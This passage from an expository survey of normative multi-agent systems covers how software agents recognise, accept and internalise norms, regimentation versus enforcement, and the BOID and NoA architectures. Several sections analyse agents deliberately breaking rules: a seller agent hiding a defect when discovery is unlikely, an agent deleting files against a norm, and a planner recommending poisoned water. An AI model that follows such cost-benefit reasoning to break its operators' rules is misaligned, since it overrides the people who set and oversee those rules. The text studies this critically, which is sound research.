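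Agents can also learn about norms by watching others, as a newcomer to a group often does. But they can't simply take the most common behaviour as the norm. Conte and Dignum point out that people know they should fasten their seat belts even where many drivers don't.

The test of motives is the hardest to program. It also fits poorly with Castelfranchi's later view that people commonly obey norms without understanding what they are for. His example is a mother who makes her child brush his teeth. She wants to prevent decay, but the child only wants to obey her and make her happy. The same is often true of governments and citizens, and Castelfranchi thinks this is partly unavoidable. He admits that people who obey in this way have no guarantee that a norm serves the common good rather than the interests of one class or of the legislators. An agent in the child's position can look for obvious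 signs that a norm serves its issuer, but otherwise has to trust the issuer.

### From belief to goal

Recognition gives the agent a belief, and a belief alone doesn't move it to act. Someone can know that a club requires its guests to wear ties and have no wish to put one on. Conte, Castelfranchi and Dignum's rule is that an agent accepts a norm only if it believes that fulfilling the norm serves a goal it already has. In simplified notation:

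ACCEPT(x, N) → BEL(x, N) ∧ GOAL(x, p) ∧ BEL(x, INSTR(fulfil(N), p))

An agent x accepts a norm N only if x believes that N exists and applies to it, and that fulfilling N is a means (INSTR, for "instrumental") to some goal p that x has. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, though a programmer who wants the agent to accept every norm that meets them can treat them as sufficient too.

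The goal p could be to avoid a fine, keep a good reputation, please the issuer or stay in a group. This condition is easy to meet, which helps explain how an agent that acts only for its own goals can accept many norms.

An agent keeps a goal it took from a norm only as long as it holds the beliefs behind that goal. Andrighetto, Villatoro and Conte (2010), in *Norm internalization in artificial societies*, compare such a goal to a plan to go to the beach because tomorrow will be sunny, which a person drops if they stop expecting sun. The agent drops its goal if it learns that the issuer has repealed the norm, or if fulfilling the norm no longer serves p.

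The 1998 paper distinguishes acceptance from internalisation, where the required behaviour itself serves the agent's goal. If q is what the norm requires, the rule becomes:

INTERNALISE(x, N) → BEL(x, N) ∧ GOAL(x, p) ∧ BEL(x, INSTR(q, p))

The only change is that q has replaced fulfil(N). A driver who wears a seat belt to avoid a fine has accepted the norm, while one who wears it to survive a crash has internalised it and will keep wearing it if parliament abolishes the law. Andrighetto and colleagues give the example of a smoker who quits because of a norm, finds after a few days that food has begun to taste again, and so has a reason not to smoke that doesn't depend on the norm.

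The choice of p also affects how far others can rely on the agent. Castelfranchi borrows Adam Smith's example of the baker, who provides our dinner out of regard for his own interest. The baker adopts the customer's goal only as a means to payment, so he may gain by cheating if he can get away with it. When two people need each other to reach one shared goal, neither can gain by cheating, because it would defeat their own goal too.

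### A seller with a weak battery

Suppose an agent sells used laptops for its user. The marketplace operator notifies it that sellers must tell buyers about any defect they know of before accepting an offer. The agent knows that one laptop's battery lasts only forty minutes.

| Test or decision | What the agent concludes | What could lead to a different result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the rule derived from a recognised norm? | No, so the agent has to examine the issuer. | The agent already recognises a norm of honest description, and can skip the next two tests. |
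| Is the issuer entitled to make this rule? | Yes. The operator makes the rules for sales in its own marketplace. | The message came from a rival seller. |
| Are the issuer's motives acceptable? | Yes. The rule protects buyers. | The operator also sells laptops and has exempted itself. |
| Does the norm concern the agent? | Yes. It is a seller and knows of a defect. | The agent only buys. |
| Does fulfilling the norm serve one of its goals? | Yes. It wants to keep its account, and the operator closes the accounts of sellers who hide defects. | The user is selling one laptop and will never come back. |
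| Should it comply in this case? | Yes, and it tells the buyer about the battery. | Another goal outweighs this one. |

The last two rows are easy to confuse. Suppose the account is worth 500 euros in future profits, and disclosing the defect lowers the laptop's price by 30 euros. If the agent expects the operator to discover a hidden defect 20 per cent of the time, hiding this one has an expected cost of 0.2 × 500 = 100 euros, so the agent discloses it. If the chance of discovery is only 5 per cent, the expected cost falls to 25 euros. The agent still has the same kind of reason to accept the norm, because disclosure helps to protect the account. But complying would now cost 30 euros to avoid an expected loss of 25, so the agent may decide to violate a norm it has accepted.

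Now suppose the agent learns that half of buyers who find an undisclosed defect return the laptop, and that each return costs the seller 80 euros. Hiding the battery problem then costs an average of 40 euros in returns alone, more than the 30 euros it saves, so disclosure is now worthwhile in itself. In the 1998 paper's terms, the agent can internalise the norm, and it would go on disclosing defects in a marketplace without the rule.

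An agent that refuses to accept the norm is still subject to it. As Castelfranchi puts it, we can decline to do what a norm requires, but we cannot cancel the duty. The seller with a single laptop may see no reason to care about the rule, and the operator may still close its account. Accepting the rule would give the seller a new goal, but the marketplace determines whom the rule binds.

The 1998 paper contains no implementation or experiment. Conte and Dignum describe it as part of a project to build norms into BDI agents and then run simulations with them. In 2001 they still listed translating their model into working agents as future work.

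López y López, Luck and d'Inverno, in *A Normative Framework for Agent-Based Systems*, also complain that many models of societies and organisations assume that agents will adopt norms and obey the authorities, without explaining why. They explain adoption through an agent's motivations, the preferences that determine how important each of its goals is at a given time. Each agent keeps a set of adopted norms and marks some as intended and others as rejected, so it can adopt a norm without complying with it.

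López y López and colleagues hold that an agent that recognises itself as a member of a society adopts that society's norms, and that its motivations explain why it joins and stays. This fits the acceptance rule if p is the goal of belonging to the society. A seller that wants to trade in the marketplace can then adopt all the rules at once, which saves it the effort of finding a separate reason to accept each one.

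### The right motive

Under the acceptance rule, any of an agent's goals can be its reason for accepting a norm. A year later, in *Prescribed mental attitudes in goal-adoption and norm-adoption*, Castelfranchi argued that norms require more than this. He starts from speech acts. A speaker can ask for the same action as an order, a favour or a plea, which in his view differ in the motive the speaker wants the hearer to have. Two people can therefore agree about what one of them should do and still be in conflict about why.

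Castelfranchi's 2013 article gives the example of a general whose soldiers might carry out an order out of friendship, pity, fear or the hope of money, or because they think the plan is good. But the general is asking them to obey simply because the right person gave the order, which is how orders are supposed to work.

In another example, an old man on a bus believes he has a right to a passenger's seat. If the passenger happens to get off at the next stop, the seat is free, but nobody has acknowledged the right. The same is true if the passenger stands up out of pity, because of a threat, or in return for two dollars. The man wants the passenger to stand up in recognition of his right to the seat.

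The man gets to sit down in every case, but Castelfranchi argues that the passenger's motive changes what the two people owe each other. The man ought to be grateful for a seat given out of pity or generosity, but he owes nothing for a seat he has a right to, and the passenger would have been at fault for keeping it.

Three selling agents might disclose a weak battery for different reasons. One copies a diagnostic report into every advertisement and does not know the norm exists. A second fears losing its account. A third discloses because the marketplace requires it and regards that as reason enough. The buyer gets the same information from all three. Under the 1998 rule the second agent has accepted the norm, but by Castelfranchi's standard only the third obeys as it should.

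Castelfranchi presents this as a claim about norms in general, which seems too strong. A tax office is usually satisfied when people pay, however much they resent it. The claim is more convincing for norms meant to express an attitude. An apology given only to avoid a fine, for example, hardly satisfies a norm that requires one. Motives also matter when nobody is checking, because the seller that fears for its account may stop disclosing defects once it knows that the operator has stopped checking. Castelfranchi similarly favours internal control because people can hardly hide what they do from themselves, and because a society whose members control themselves spends less on surveillance and punishment.

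Other agents cannot see a motive directly, which makes the designer's task difficult. The operator would have to infer it from what sellers do when disclosure is costly and discovery is unlikely.

### A norm followed for its own sake

Castelfranchi's two positions are in tension. Under the acceptance rule, an agent needs a further goal before it accepts a norm. But Castelfranchi also holds that adopting a norm is ideally "non-instrumental", and that people who obey to avoid punishment fall short of this ideal.

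One way to reconcile them is to let p be the goal of respecting norms, or of respecting the authority that issued them. The third seller has this goal for its own sake. Disclosing the defect serves the goal, so the rule holds, even though the seller isn't acting for the sake of its account or its profits. Castelfranchi's wording supports this reading, since he writes of a non-instrumental goal of respecting the authority and its norms.

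The solution is consistent, but if "respecting norms" can count as the further goal, a theorist can explain any case of acceptance by assuming that the agent had this goal, so the rule excludes very little. This is less of a problem in a program, where anyone can check whether the list of goals includes respect for norms. The solution also fits badly with someone who cares about one norm in particular, such as a person who values keeping promises for its own sake but has no respect for rules as such.

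It also leaves open where the goal of respecting norms comes from. A self-interested agent takes on new goals only as means to old ones, so it can never acquire a goal that it values for its own sake. Either the designer builds the goal in, or some other process has to produce it. Castelfranchi thinks upbringing does much to produce it in people. A mother first tells her child "I don't want you to say dirty words", later "one should not say dirty words", and finally refuses to explain why. He finds it paradoxical that people use punishment to teach others to obey for reasons other than fear of punishment.

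Andrighetto and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the 1998 paper, tried to describe such a process. They define internalisation as a mental process that starts from a norm and produces a new terminal goal, which the agent pursues for its own sake. In the 1998 paper, a seller had internalised the disclosure norm if disclosure served some other goal, such as avoiding returns. Under the new definition, disclosure itself has to become a terminal goal for the seller.

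The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan have a scale that can cover both meanings. It runs from behaviour that depends entirely on outside rewards and punishments to behaviour that has become part of a person's identity. A person who exercises because they accept that it is good for their health is partway along this scale, close to what the 1998 paper called internalisation. The later definition is nearer the identity end. Villatoro, Andrighetto and colleagues also argue that internalisation comes in degrees in *Self-Policing Through Norm Internalization* (2015).

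### Building an agent that internalises

According to Andrighetto and colleagues, people are more likely to internalise a norm if it agrees with their existing beliefs and values, if following it turns out to benefit them, or if they often have to act too quickly to think. Internalising a norm also saves the effort of repeated calculation. A driver who has weighed the costs and benefits of stopping at a red light many times, always with the same result, may as well stop weighing them. Finally, people are more likely to internalise a norm that is salient, meaning active and important within the group.

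Their agent, EMIL-I-A, uses the last two. It is a BDI agent that at first compares what it would lose by following a norm with the risk of punishment. It internalises the norm once the norm's salience and the amount of calculation the agent has already done both pass their thresholds. From then on it follows the norm without calculating.

The agent keeps updating its estimate of the norm's salience from what it does and sees. Its own cooperation raises the estimate, and so does a punishment that comes with a message about the norm. Unpunished defections lower it. If salience falls far enough, the agent goes back to comparing costs and benefits.

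The researchers tested this with 100 agents. Ten were educators, which held a norm of cooperation from the start and sent messages about it. The rest were internalisers or strategic agents. The strategic agents had no representation of norms and repeated whatever had worked best. In each round the agents met in pairs and played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent could punish a defector, losing 1 unit itself and taking 4 from the defector. Before internalising the norm, an internaliser violated it whenever it estimated the chance of punishment at 30 per cent or less.

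In one version, punishment became impossible after step 600, by about which time the internalisers had internalised the norm. Cooperation remained stable in groups with many internalisers but not in groups with few. When strategic agents were the majority, they began to defect, the norm lost salience, and the internalisers returned to their calculations.

The experiment shows that an agent can learn to follow a norm under threat of punishment and keep following it, at least for a time, after the threat has gone. Whether the agent follows the norm for its own sake is less clear. Andrighetto and colleagues criticise the modeller Joshua Epstein for treating internalisation as learning not to think about a norm, but their own agent also follows a norm automatically once it has internalised it. The main difference is that their agent can start thinking about the norm again.

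Castelfranchi considers such automatic behaviour a shortcut that normally grows out of real acceptance. A driver stops at a red light without thinking, but if an ambulance comes up behind, the driver remembers that there is a rule and may decide to break it. EMIL-I-A has a simple version of this ability to reconsider, but a decline in the norm's standing within the group triggers it. A seller that valued honesty for its own sake would have no reason to give it up just because other sellers were hiding defects and getting away with it.

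The implemented agent therefore has a habit and a way to suspend it, but not the terminal goal in the definition. Batzke and Ernst (2023), in *Conditions and Effects of Norm Internalization*, still listed the circumstances in which internalisation occurs among the open questions.

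## Should an agent be able to break a norm?

Castelfranchi's driver may decide to cross a red light to let an ambulance through. An agent limited by social laws or by Boman's module cannot make that decision. Conte, Castelfranchi and Dignum objected that such an agent cannot resolve a conflict between two norms or respond sensibly to unforeseen cases.

Dignum and colleagues, in their 2000 paper on BDI agents, mention a norm against deleting files. Most people would want an agent to break this norm if a file contained a virus, but a filter that excludes every deletion would prevent that. The designer can write an exception for viruses, but will need another if someone accidentally uploads a list of passwords to a public folder. If a second norm requires the agent to remove passwords from public folders, deleting the file violates the first norm and leaving it violates the second, so the filter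 rejects both options.

*Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) calls the two approaches regimentation and enforcement. Regimentation treats norms as hard constraints that the agent cannot break. Enforcement lets the agent choose whether to comply, but punishes violations or rewards compliance. For example, a server could regiment a norm against deleting files by refusing every delete command, or enforce it by carrying out the command and then suspending the agent's account.

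### Norms as goals about the agent's own reasoning

In *Deliberative Normative Agents* (1999), Castelfranchi, Dignum and colleagues made the main proposal for agents that can break norms. They assumed that norms are useful in a society of agents, and claimed that "intelligent" violation can be useful too. In an intelligent violation, the agent has an explicit representation of the norm, takes it into account, and decides against following it. This differs from an accidental violation, such as a robot drifting into the wrong lane because its sensor has failed.

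They worked out the design in DESIRE, a framework for building agents from separate components. The agent can learn of a norm through communication and adopt it. It then uses the norm as a meta-goal, a goal about how it handles its own goals and plans. "The laptop is sold" is an ordinary goal because it describes a state of the world. A meta-goal might be to give honesty more weight than speed when choosing how to sell the laptop.

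A norm can therefore affect four processes. The seller with the weak battery shows what this could mean in practice:

| Process | What the agent does | Possible effect of the norm that sellers disclose defects |
|---|---|---|
| Goal generation | Produces goals it might pursue | The agent considers a new goal, that the buyer knows about the battery. |
| Goal selection | Chooses among those goals | It weighs this goal against getting the highest price. |
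| Plan generation | Works out ways to reach the chosen goals | It looks for ways to tell the buyer, such as a line in the advertisement. |
| Plan selection | Chooses among those plans | It prefers a plan in which the buyer learns of the defect before paying. |

Boman's filter could only reject an advertisement that hides the defect, but a norm that also affects the earlier processes can lead the agent to write a better advertisement.

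The agent can also decide against the norm at several points. It may consider the goal of telling the buyer and choose not to pursue it, or pursue it and find no workable plan. But Castelfranchi and colleagues give no concrete procedure for deciding whether to comply. Their architecture shows where the decision belongs, and whoever builds the agent has to decide how strong a reason it needs to break a norm. Other agents can't rely on it if weak reasons are enough, but if no reason is ever strong enough, it behaves much as it would with a filter.

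### Reasons for not complying

The 1998 paper on norm acceptance separates recognising a norm, accepting it and complying with it, and an agent can fall short at each stage. Dignum and colleagues add reasons that arise when a BDI agent processes a norm. Applied to the norm against deleting files, the reasons are:

| Reason | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent does not recognise the norm. | It is new to the server and has not received the rule. |
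| The norm does not apply at present. | The rule covers shared folders, and this file is in the agent's own folder. |
| The agent has not accepted the norm. | It is on the server for one day and sees no benefit in following the rule. |
| The norm conflicts with another norm or an obligation. | The agent has promised a user to remove the list of passwords. |
| The norm conflicts with an existing intention. | The agent is halfway through clearing space for a backup. |
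| Another goal outweighs the norm. | The agent needs the space to finish its user's work on time. |
| Following the norm would defeat its purpose. | The file contains a virus that will destroy the other files. |

These cases call for different responses. An agent that does not know the rule needs to be told it, and a fine would be a slow way to do that. An agent that deletes a file from its own folder has not violated anything. The agent that wants more space for its user's work has violated the norm deliberately, but the server's other users have little reason to welcome the violation.

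The virus example is the best argument for letting agents break norms. It is also hard to program, because the agent has to know that the norm exists to protect people's files. An agent that knows only the norm's wording can't tell that deleting a file to stop the virus would serve the norm's purpose. Like the child who brushes his teeth only to obey his mother, it has little basis for judging when to break the norm.

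### What a violation costs

The seller with the weak battery compared the expected cost of hiding the defect with the cost of disclosing it. In general, if q is the chance of being caught, F the punishment and c the cost of complying, the agent complies when

q × F > c

Suppose an agent plans stops for a delivery van. Parking legally costs 12 euros, including the driver's extra time, and the fine for stopping in a bus lane is 60 euros. If the agent expects inspectors to catch the van 15 per cent of the time, the expected fine is 0.15 × 60 = 9 euros, so the van stops in the bus lane. At 25 per cent the expected fine is 15 euros, and the van parks legally. The two options cost the same when the chance of being caught is 12 ÷ 60, or 20 per cent.

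The city can influence the decision by sending more inspectors or raising the fine. If it catches only one van in a hundred, the fine must exceed 1,200 euros to deter this agent. The delay to passengers on the bus behind the van affects the agent's choice only if the city took it into account when setting the fine.

Dignum and colleagues accept that such a calculation may explain some behaviour, but say it is usually not the only reason for fulfilling an obligation, since decent societies also seem to have a general norm of doing so. An agent may accept this general norm or not, which gives four cases for the delivery van:

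| | Expected fine of 9 euros | Expected fine of 15 euros |
|---|---|---|
| The agent accepts the general norm | It parks legally unless it has a stronger reason not to. | It parks legally and has two reasons to do so. |
| The agent does not accept it | It stops in the bus lane. | It parks legally because of the fine. |

Dignum and colleagues think that when a norm carries no punishment, an agent decides whether to adopt it only by the benefits it sees in doing so. This is hard to reconcile with Castelfranchi's view that people should ideally follow a norm out of respect for it. It also seems odd that respect should give an agent an extra reason to pay a parking fine but not to follow a custom.

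A designer might try to fix the calculation by putting a price on breaking the general norm. If breaking an obligation counts as a loss of 5 euros in itself, the van's expected loss rises from 9 to 14 euros, and it parks legally. Dignum and colleagues see two problems with agents that rely on a fixed utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome. The agent's social attitude never changes, so it treats a partner that has just cheated it like any other. The norm also has the same influence in every situation, although a norm against deleting files should count for very little when the file contains a virus.

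The objection applies when breaking a norm always carries the same loss of utility. But a utility function can take circumstances into account, so a designer could set the loss to zero for infected files and raise it for loyal partners. The designer would then have to list the circumstances that matter, much like listing the exceptions to a filter.

### Predicting the enforcer

The calculation takes the chance of punishment as given, but that chance often depends on another agent's decision. Guido Boella and Leonardo Lesmo therefore modelled an obligation as a relation between two agents. One has to respect the norm, while the other watches for violations and can punish them. Before deciding what to do, the first agent has to predict how the second will respond.

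Suppose a marketplace operator spends 20 euros to investigate a complaint and collects a 60-euro fine if the complaint is justified. If the operator thinks a complaint has a 50 per cent chance of being justified, it expects to collect 30 euros, so it investigates. If the seller has a clean record, the operator may put the chance at 20 per cent. It then expects to collect only 12 euros, so it doesn't investigate.

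A seller with a good model of the operator can predict that it will probably get away with one violation, but that the operator will be more suspicious after several complaints. A seller that uses the average rate of punishment will overestimate the risk at first and underestimate it later. In this example, a better model of the operator makes an honest seller more likely to cheat once.

An agent that can predict how the enforcer will respond may also be able to commit useful violations. If every deletion carries a fixed fine, an agent may leave an infected file alone even though everyone on the server wants it deleted. If the agent expects the operator to accept its explanation, it can delete the file without expecting a fine. But this works only if the agent and the operator agree on what counts as a good reason, and people who break rules on principle often fail to convince the authorities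 that they were right.

Later work, such as *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems* (2023), considers what such an explanation should contain. The paper starts from a tension between respecting norms and departing from them when blind obedience would lead to a worse outcome. Its framework, which comes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, involves objective, subjective and practical claims about whether a deviation is suitable. In the case of the deleted file, the agent might claim that the file contained a virus, that it sincerely meant to protect the server, and that deleting the file was the right thing to do. The operator can check for the virus with a scanner, but would find it harder to check what the agent meant to do. Even if the two agreed on all the facts, they could still disagree about whether the deletion was right.

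### Planning after an earthquake

Shams and colleagues argue that an agent may be better off violating a norm if complying would put an important goal out of reach or prevent it from following a more important norm. They illustrate their method with an agent that advises people who are responding to an earthquake. The agent proposes courses of action for two goals:

- **Running a hospital**, worth 25 units. This requires medics, water and medicines.
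- **Organising a camp for survivors**, worth 18 units. This requires a secure area and a shelter.

Two norms apply. Nobody may build a shelter within three time units of detecting shocks, and a violation carries a penalty of 5 units. If someone detects poison in the water, the team must stop distributing water for two time units, and a violation carries a penalty of 10.

The program stores each norm as a list of five items: its type, the action that triggers it, the action it concerns, the deadline and the penalty for violating it. The rule about shelters becomes ⟨prohibition, detect shock, build shelter, 3, 5⟩. If the team starts checking for shocks at time 3 and the check takes one unit, the prohibition lasts until time 7. A shelter takes four units to build, so a team that waits can't have one before time 11.

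The agent generates plans that comply with the norms as well as plans that violate them, and compares them by adding up the goals and subtracting the violations:

Utility of a plan = value of the goals it achieves − cost of the norms it violates

The possible plans depend on the situation. The following calculations use the figures from the example:

| Plan | Goals | Violations | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
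| Wait as both norms require, then achieve both goals | 25 + 18 | 0 | 43 |
| Achieve both goals at once and break both norms | 25 + 18 | 5 + 10 | 28 |
| Organise only the camp, after waiting | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Run only the hospital and keep the water on | 25 | 10 | 15 |

If the team has time to wait, the agent recommends the first plan, which breaks no norm. But if the team can achieve neither goal by waiting, a strict filter would exclude every useful plan. The agent designed by Shams and colleagues then recommends the plan that breaks both norms, because its total of 28 is the highest left. It can't recommend doing nothing, because a solution in their model has to achieve at least one goal.

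That recommendation includes distributing water after someone has found poison in it. The arithmetic is correct, since the hospital is worth 25 units and the penalty for the violation is only 10. But the hospital's requirements specify only that it has water, not that the water is safe to drink. Most people would say that 10 is far too low a penalty for this violation, or that a hospital that gives its patients poisoned water has not achieved its goal.

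The figures only illustrate the method, and a designer could correct this mistake quickly. Such mistakes would be harder to find in a system with hundreds of goals and norms. Shams and colleagues can guarantee that the agent chooses a plan with the highest utility, and they think this justifies occasional violations. That justification depends on how accurate the numbers are. In their scenario people make the final decision and could reject the plan, but an agent that controlled the water supply itself might carry it out.

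### The case for making violations impossible

Some arguments for regimentation depend on how often an agent will be wrong about when to break a norm. Suppose an agent considers 1,000 deletions that a norm forbids, and only one is justified, because that file contains a virus. The agent recognises the virus, but it also wrongly believes it has good reason to delete the file in 1 per cent of the other 999 cases. It will delete one infected file and about ten files that people wanted to keep.

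Letting this agent use its judgement is worthwhile only if the virus would do more than ten times as much damage as a lost file. That may well be true if the virus could wipe the whole server, or if people can easily recover deleted files from the server's backups. But if a wrongful deletion and a virus do about equal damage, letting the agent break the norm does far more harm than good. A designer who can't estimate the agent's error rate has a good reason to start with regimentation.

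Other agents also benefit when they can predict what an agent will do. Dignum and colleagues recommend norms partly because agents that tend to follow them can anticipate one another's behaviour fairly reliably, but in some places this is not reliable enough. Suppose 100 robots pass a blind corner each day, and each keeps to the right with a probability of 99.9 per cent, independently of the others. The chance that all of them do so on a given day is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent, so on roughly one day in ten at least one robot comes around the corner on the wrong side. The others would have to slow down every time and would lose part of the benefit of the traffic rule.

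Punishment is also a weak safeguard when a single violation can cause a disaster. If an agent's only asset is an account worth 500 euros, a fine of a million euros deters it no more than a fine of 500. The operator can close the account after the agent has released a dangerous chemical or published thousands of medical records, but this doesn't undo the harm. Regimentation prevents the action, if the mechanism works and the designer has identified the right action to prevent.

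A server that refuses commands to delete files can stop any program from deleting them, whoever wrote it and whatever its goals, whereas Boman's module protects the files only from agents that describe their options accurately and follow its advice. On an open network, therefore, regimentation usually has to be part of the environment.

Even there, it is easier to apply to prohibitions than to obligations. A server can block a deletion, but a marketplace cannot guarantee that a parcel arrives on time. The courier may fall ill, or the seller may not send anything. Shams and colleagues point out that agents may be unable to comply with a norm as well as unwilling. For most duties to deliver, repair or reply, the marketplace has to detect failures and respond to them, for example with a refund.

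### Which tasks suit which approach

Several features of a task bear on the choice:

| Feature | Favours regimentation | Favours enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Damage from one wrongful violation | Very large or irreversible | Small, or easy to compensate |
| Justified exceptions | Rare, or easy to list in advance | Frequent and hard to foresee |
| The agent's judgement | Unknown or poor | Tested in similar cases |
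| What the norm requires | Not doing something the system can block | Doing something, often with outside help |
| Checking for violations | Hard to do afterwards | Cheap and reliable |
| Need for coordination | Others depend on every agent complying | Others can cope with a few violations |

These features can favour different designs. A norm against publishing medical records protects against serious harm, which favours regimentation, but a doctor in an emergency may need information that the rules do not allow the system to release. The designer could prevent the software agent from breaking the norm by itself but let the doctor override the block, and have someone review every override.

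Agents in some simulations have to be able to break norms because people do. Kammler, Mellema and Dignum (2022) designed an architecture for simulations that evaluate policies, such as those governments adopted during the COVID-19 pandemic. Their agents reason about the consequences of a norm, treat the norm as a motive as well as a limit, and can violate it. If every simulated resident obeyed a curfew, the simulation would probably overestimate how much the curfew slowed the virus. A wrongful violation in a simulation harms nobody, so there is little reason to prevent it.

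A designer can also regiment some norms and enforce others in the same system. In the earthquake example, the designer could remove every plan that distributes water after someone has found poison, but keep the penalty of 5 units for building a shelter too soon. If waiting would make both goals impossible, the agent could still recommend organising the camp and breaking the shelter rule, for a total of 18 − 5 = 13. The best total would fall from 28 to 13 because the team would have to give up the hospital. Most people would accept that loss to keep poisoned water away from the patients.

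## What does an agent do when its duties clash with each other or with its own wishes?

An agent that gives up a hospital to avoid distributing poisoned water gives up a goal for the sake of a norm. An obligation can also conflict with a desire, as when a person wants to smoke in an office where smoking is forbidden. Two obligations can conflict, as when an honest answer would be impolite. A new obligation can conflict with an existing intention, as when someone who has arranged to attend a conference learns that they have to visit their mother-in-law that weekend.

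These examples come from *The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001), which lists fifteen such conflicts within and between an agent's beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. The paper considers an agent with more input than it can act on. The agent's main problem is to decide which desires and obligations to follow, before working out how to fulfil them.

### An order of priority

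BOID is named after beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Each of the four has its own component, which contains conditional rules of the form "if a, then w". The agent uses these rules to build up a set of conclusions E:

1. It puts its observations into E.
2. It finds every rule that applies. A rule applies if a is in E and the opposite of w is not.
3. It uses the applicable rule with the highest priority and adds w to E.
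4. It goes back to step 2, and stops when no rule adds anything new.

A conclusion already in E blocks any later rule that contradicts it, so the outcome of a clash depends on the order in which the agent uses its rules. In the simplest version, the designer ranks the components, and the agent uses all the rules in one component before any in the next.

An agent's beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires can be ranked in 24 ways. Broersen and colleagues keep the six rankings that put beliefs first, and call agents that use them realistic. An agent that ranked desires above beliefs could fall into wishful thinking, such as concluding that it will take a long vacation even though it cannot get time off work.

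The six rankings lead to different behaviour in the office and the conference examples, and in a third case where someone who intends to catch a plane would like to take a nap:

| Order | Smokes in the office? | Conference or mother-in-law? | Plane or nap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIOD | No | Conference | Plane |
| BIDO | Yes | Conference | Plane |
| BOID | No | Mother-in-law | Plane |
| BODI | No | Mother-in-law | Nap |
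| BDIO | Yes | Conference | Nap |
| BDOI | Yes | Mother-in-law | Nap |

An agent is "social" if its obligations come before its desires and "selfish" if its desires come first. It is "simple-minded", or stable, if its intentions come before both. A social agent that is also simple-minded may therefore neglect a duty. With the order BIOD (beliefs, intentions, obligations, desires), it goes to a conference as intended instead of visiting its mother-in-law, unless something makes it reconsider its intentions. A selfish agent with the order BDOI smokes in the office because its desires come before its obligations, but it cancels the conference to visit its mother-in-law because its obligations come before its intentions.

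### The same trip twice

The paper's most complicated example involves all four components. An agent intends to go to a conference, where it would like to stay in a better hotel, but it has an obligation not to spend too much. The budget covers an expensive flight with a cheap hotel, or a cheap flight with a better hotel. The agent knows that a secretary has already booked the expensive flight. Its rules are:

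| Component | Rule |
|---|---|
| Belief | The flight is expensive. |
| Belief | If the trip stays within budget, the flight is cheap and the hotel is better. |
| Belief | If the trip stays within budget, the flight is expensive and the hotel is cheap. |
| Belief | If the flight is expensive and the hotel is better, the trip costs too much. |
| Intention | The agent attends the conference. |
| Obligation | If the agent attends the conference, the trip stays within budget. |
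| Desire | The hotel is better. |

The second and third rules represent alternatives, and the agent can use only the one that fits the flight. (The printed rules attach the wrong hotel to each flight, but the paper's prose and results agree with this version. The paper also leaves out the fourth belief. Without it, nothing would contradict the obligation, and a selfish agent would conclude that its expensive trip stays within budget.)

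The social agent has the order BIOD and the selfish agent has BIDO:

| Step | Social agent | Selfish agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Belief: the flight is expensive. | Belief: the flight is expensive. |
| 2 | Intention: it attends the conference. | Intention: it attends the conference. |
| 3 | Obligation: the trip stays within budget. | Desire: the hotel is better. |
| 4 | Belief: the hotel is therefore cheap. | Belief: the trip therefore costs too much. |
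| 5 | The desire for a better hotel no longer applies. | The obligation to stay within budget no longer applies. |

Both agents have the same rules and the same information. The social agent stays in the cheap hotel and the selfish one in the better hotel only because they take obligations and desires in a different order.

At step 4, each agent goes back to its beliefs before considering anything else. Broersen and colleagues included this feedback so that an agent works out the effects of a choice before committing to it. They took the problem from Dignum's example of Al and the duty to warn Bob.

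Ranking the components cannot settle a clash between honesty and politeness, because both are obligations. The designer can instead give each rule its own priority, as in the researchers' first prototype. In the second prototype, rules within a component applied in the order they appeared in the program. A more general version of BOID builds several sets of conclusions, one for each way of resolving the clash, and then selects one. The paper lists possible selection methods, including random choice, and states that all have drawbacks.

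### Labels and permissions

Duties often clash because they come from different people. Dignum's logic lets an agent record conflicting obligations to different creditors, but the agent still has to find out whether it can act without breaking a norm. *NoA* (Kollingbaum and Norman, 2003) describes an architecture that does this. In NoA, short for "normative agent", obligations motivate the agent to act, prohibitions restrict it, and permissions allow it to pursue certain activities. Kollingbaum and Norman tried the architecture on automated business transactions, where agents have to carry out contracts correctly.

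A contract with no internal contradictions can still conflict with the next one the agent signs. In *Norm Refinement*, Kollingbaum, Norman and colleagues give the example of a research laboratory that has agreed to analyse a company's data. The contract forbids the laboratory to disclose the data, and its budget does not cover extra costs. Two online services can do the analysis, but the free one requires users to make their data public and the one that keeps the data private is expensive.

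Each plan in NoA lists the effects it will have, so the agent can check it against its norms. A plan p is consistent if it meets three conditions:

- p is not a forbidden action.
- None of p's effects is a forbidden state.
- None of p's effects undoes something the agent has an obligation to achieve.

The agent then looks at all the plans that would fulfil an obligation. The obligation is strongly consistent if all of these plans are consistent, weakly consistent if at least one is, and inconsistent if none is. For the laboratory's duty to deliver the analysis, the results depend on what the company permits:

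| What the company permits | Free service | Commercial service | Duty to deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither disclosure nor the extra cost | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
| The extra cost | Inconsistent | Consistent | Weakly consistent |
| Both | Consistent | Consistent | Strongly consistent |

These results are labels, and the agent keeps the inconsistent plans. According to *Informed Deliberation during Norm-Governed Practical Reasoning* (2006), the labels also connect each problematic action with the norms involved, and the agent can still choose to violate those norms. The laboratory's agent could therefore use the free service even though the labels would show that doing so breaks the confidentiality agreement.

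An explicit permission in NoA can override a prohibition for the actions it covers, unlike in Boman's filter or the standard logic, where a permission amounts to the absence of a prohibition. The permission's scope determines how far it resolves a conflict between a prohibition and an obligation. Suppose an agent can move block a or b from place r or s to place u or v, which makes eight possible moves. A prohibition on moving block a rules out four of them. If the agent also has an obligation to move block a from r to either destination, both ways of fulfilling it are forbidden, so the obligation is inconsistent. Permission to move a from r to u makes the obligation weakly consistent, and permission to move a from r to either destination makes it strongly consistent.

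A permission can also have a time limit. In *Supervised Interaction*, Kollingbaum and Norman develop a contract language in which one condition starts a permission and another ends it, giving the agent a window in which to act.

The labels help an agent work out what to ask for when it renegotiates a contract. The laboratory can request a larger budget or a release from confidentiality, and either would be enough. Asking the people who made the norms to change them is a sensible way to deal with clashing duties, and is one of several strategies that Kollingbaum and colleagues present. But it requires time and a willing partner. If the company refuses both requests, the agent can tell from the labels that every option breaks a norm, but not which option to choose.

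### Ruling out one version of a plan

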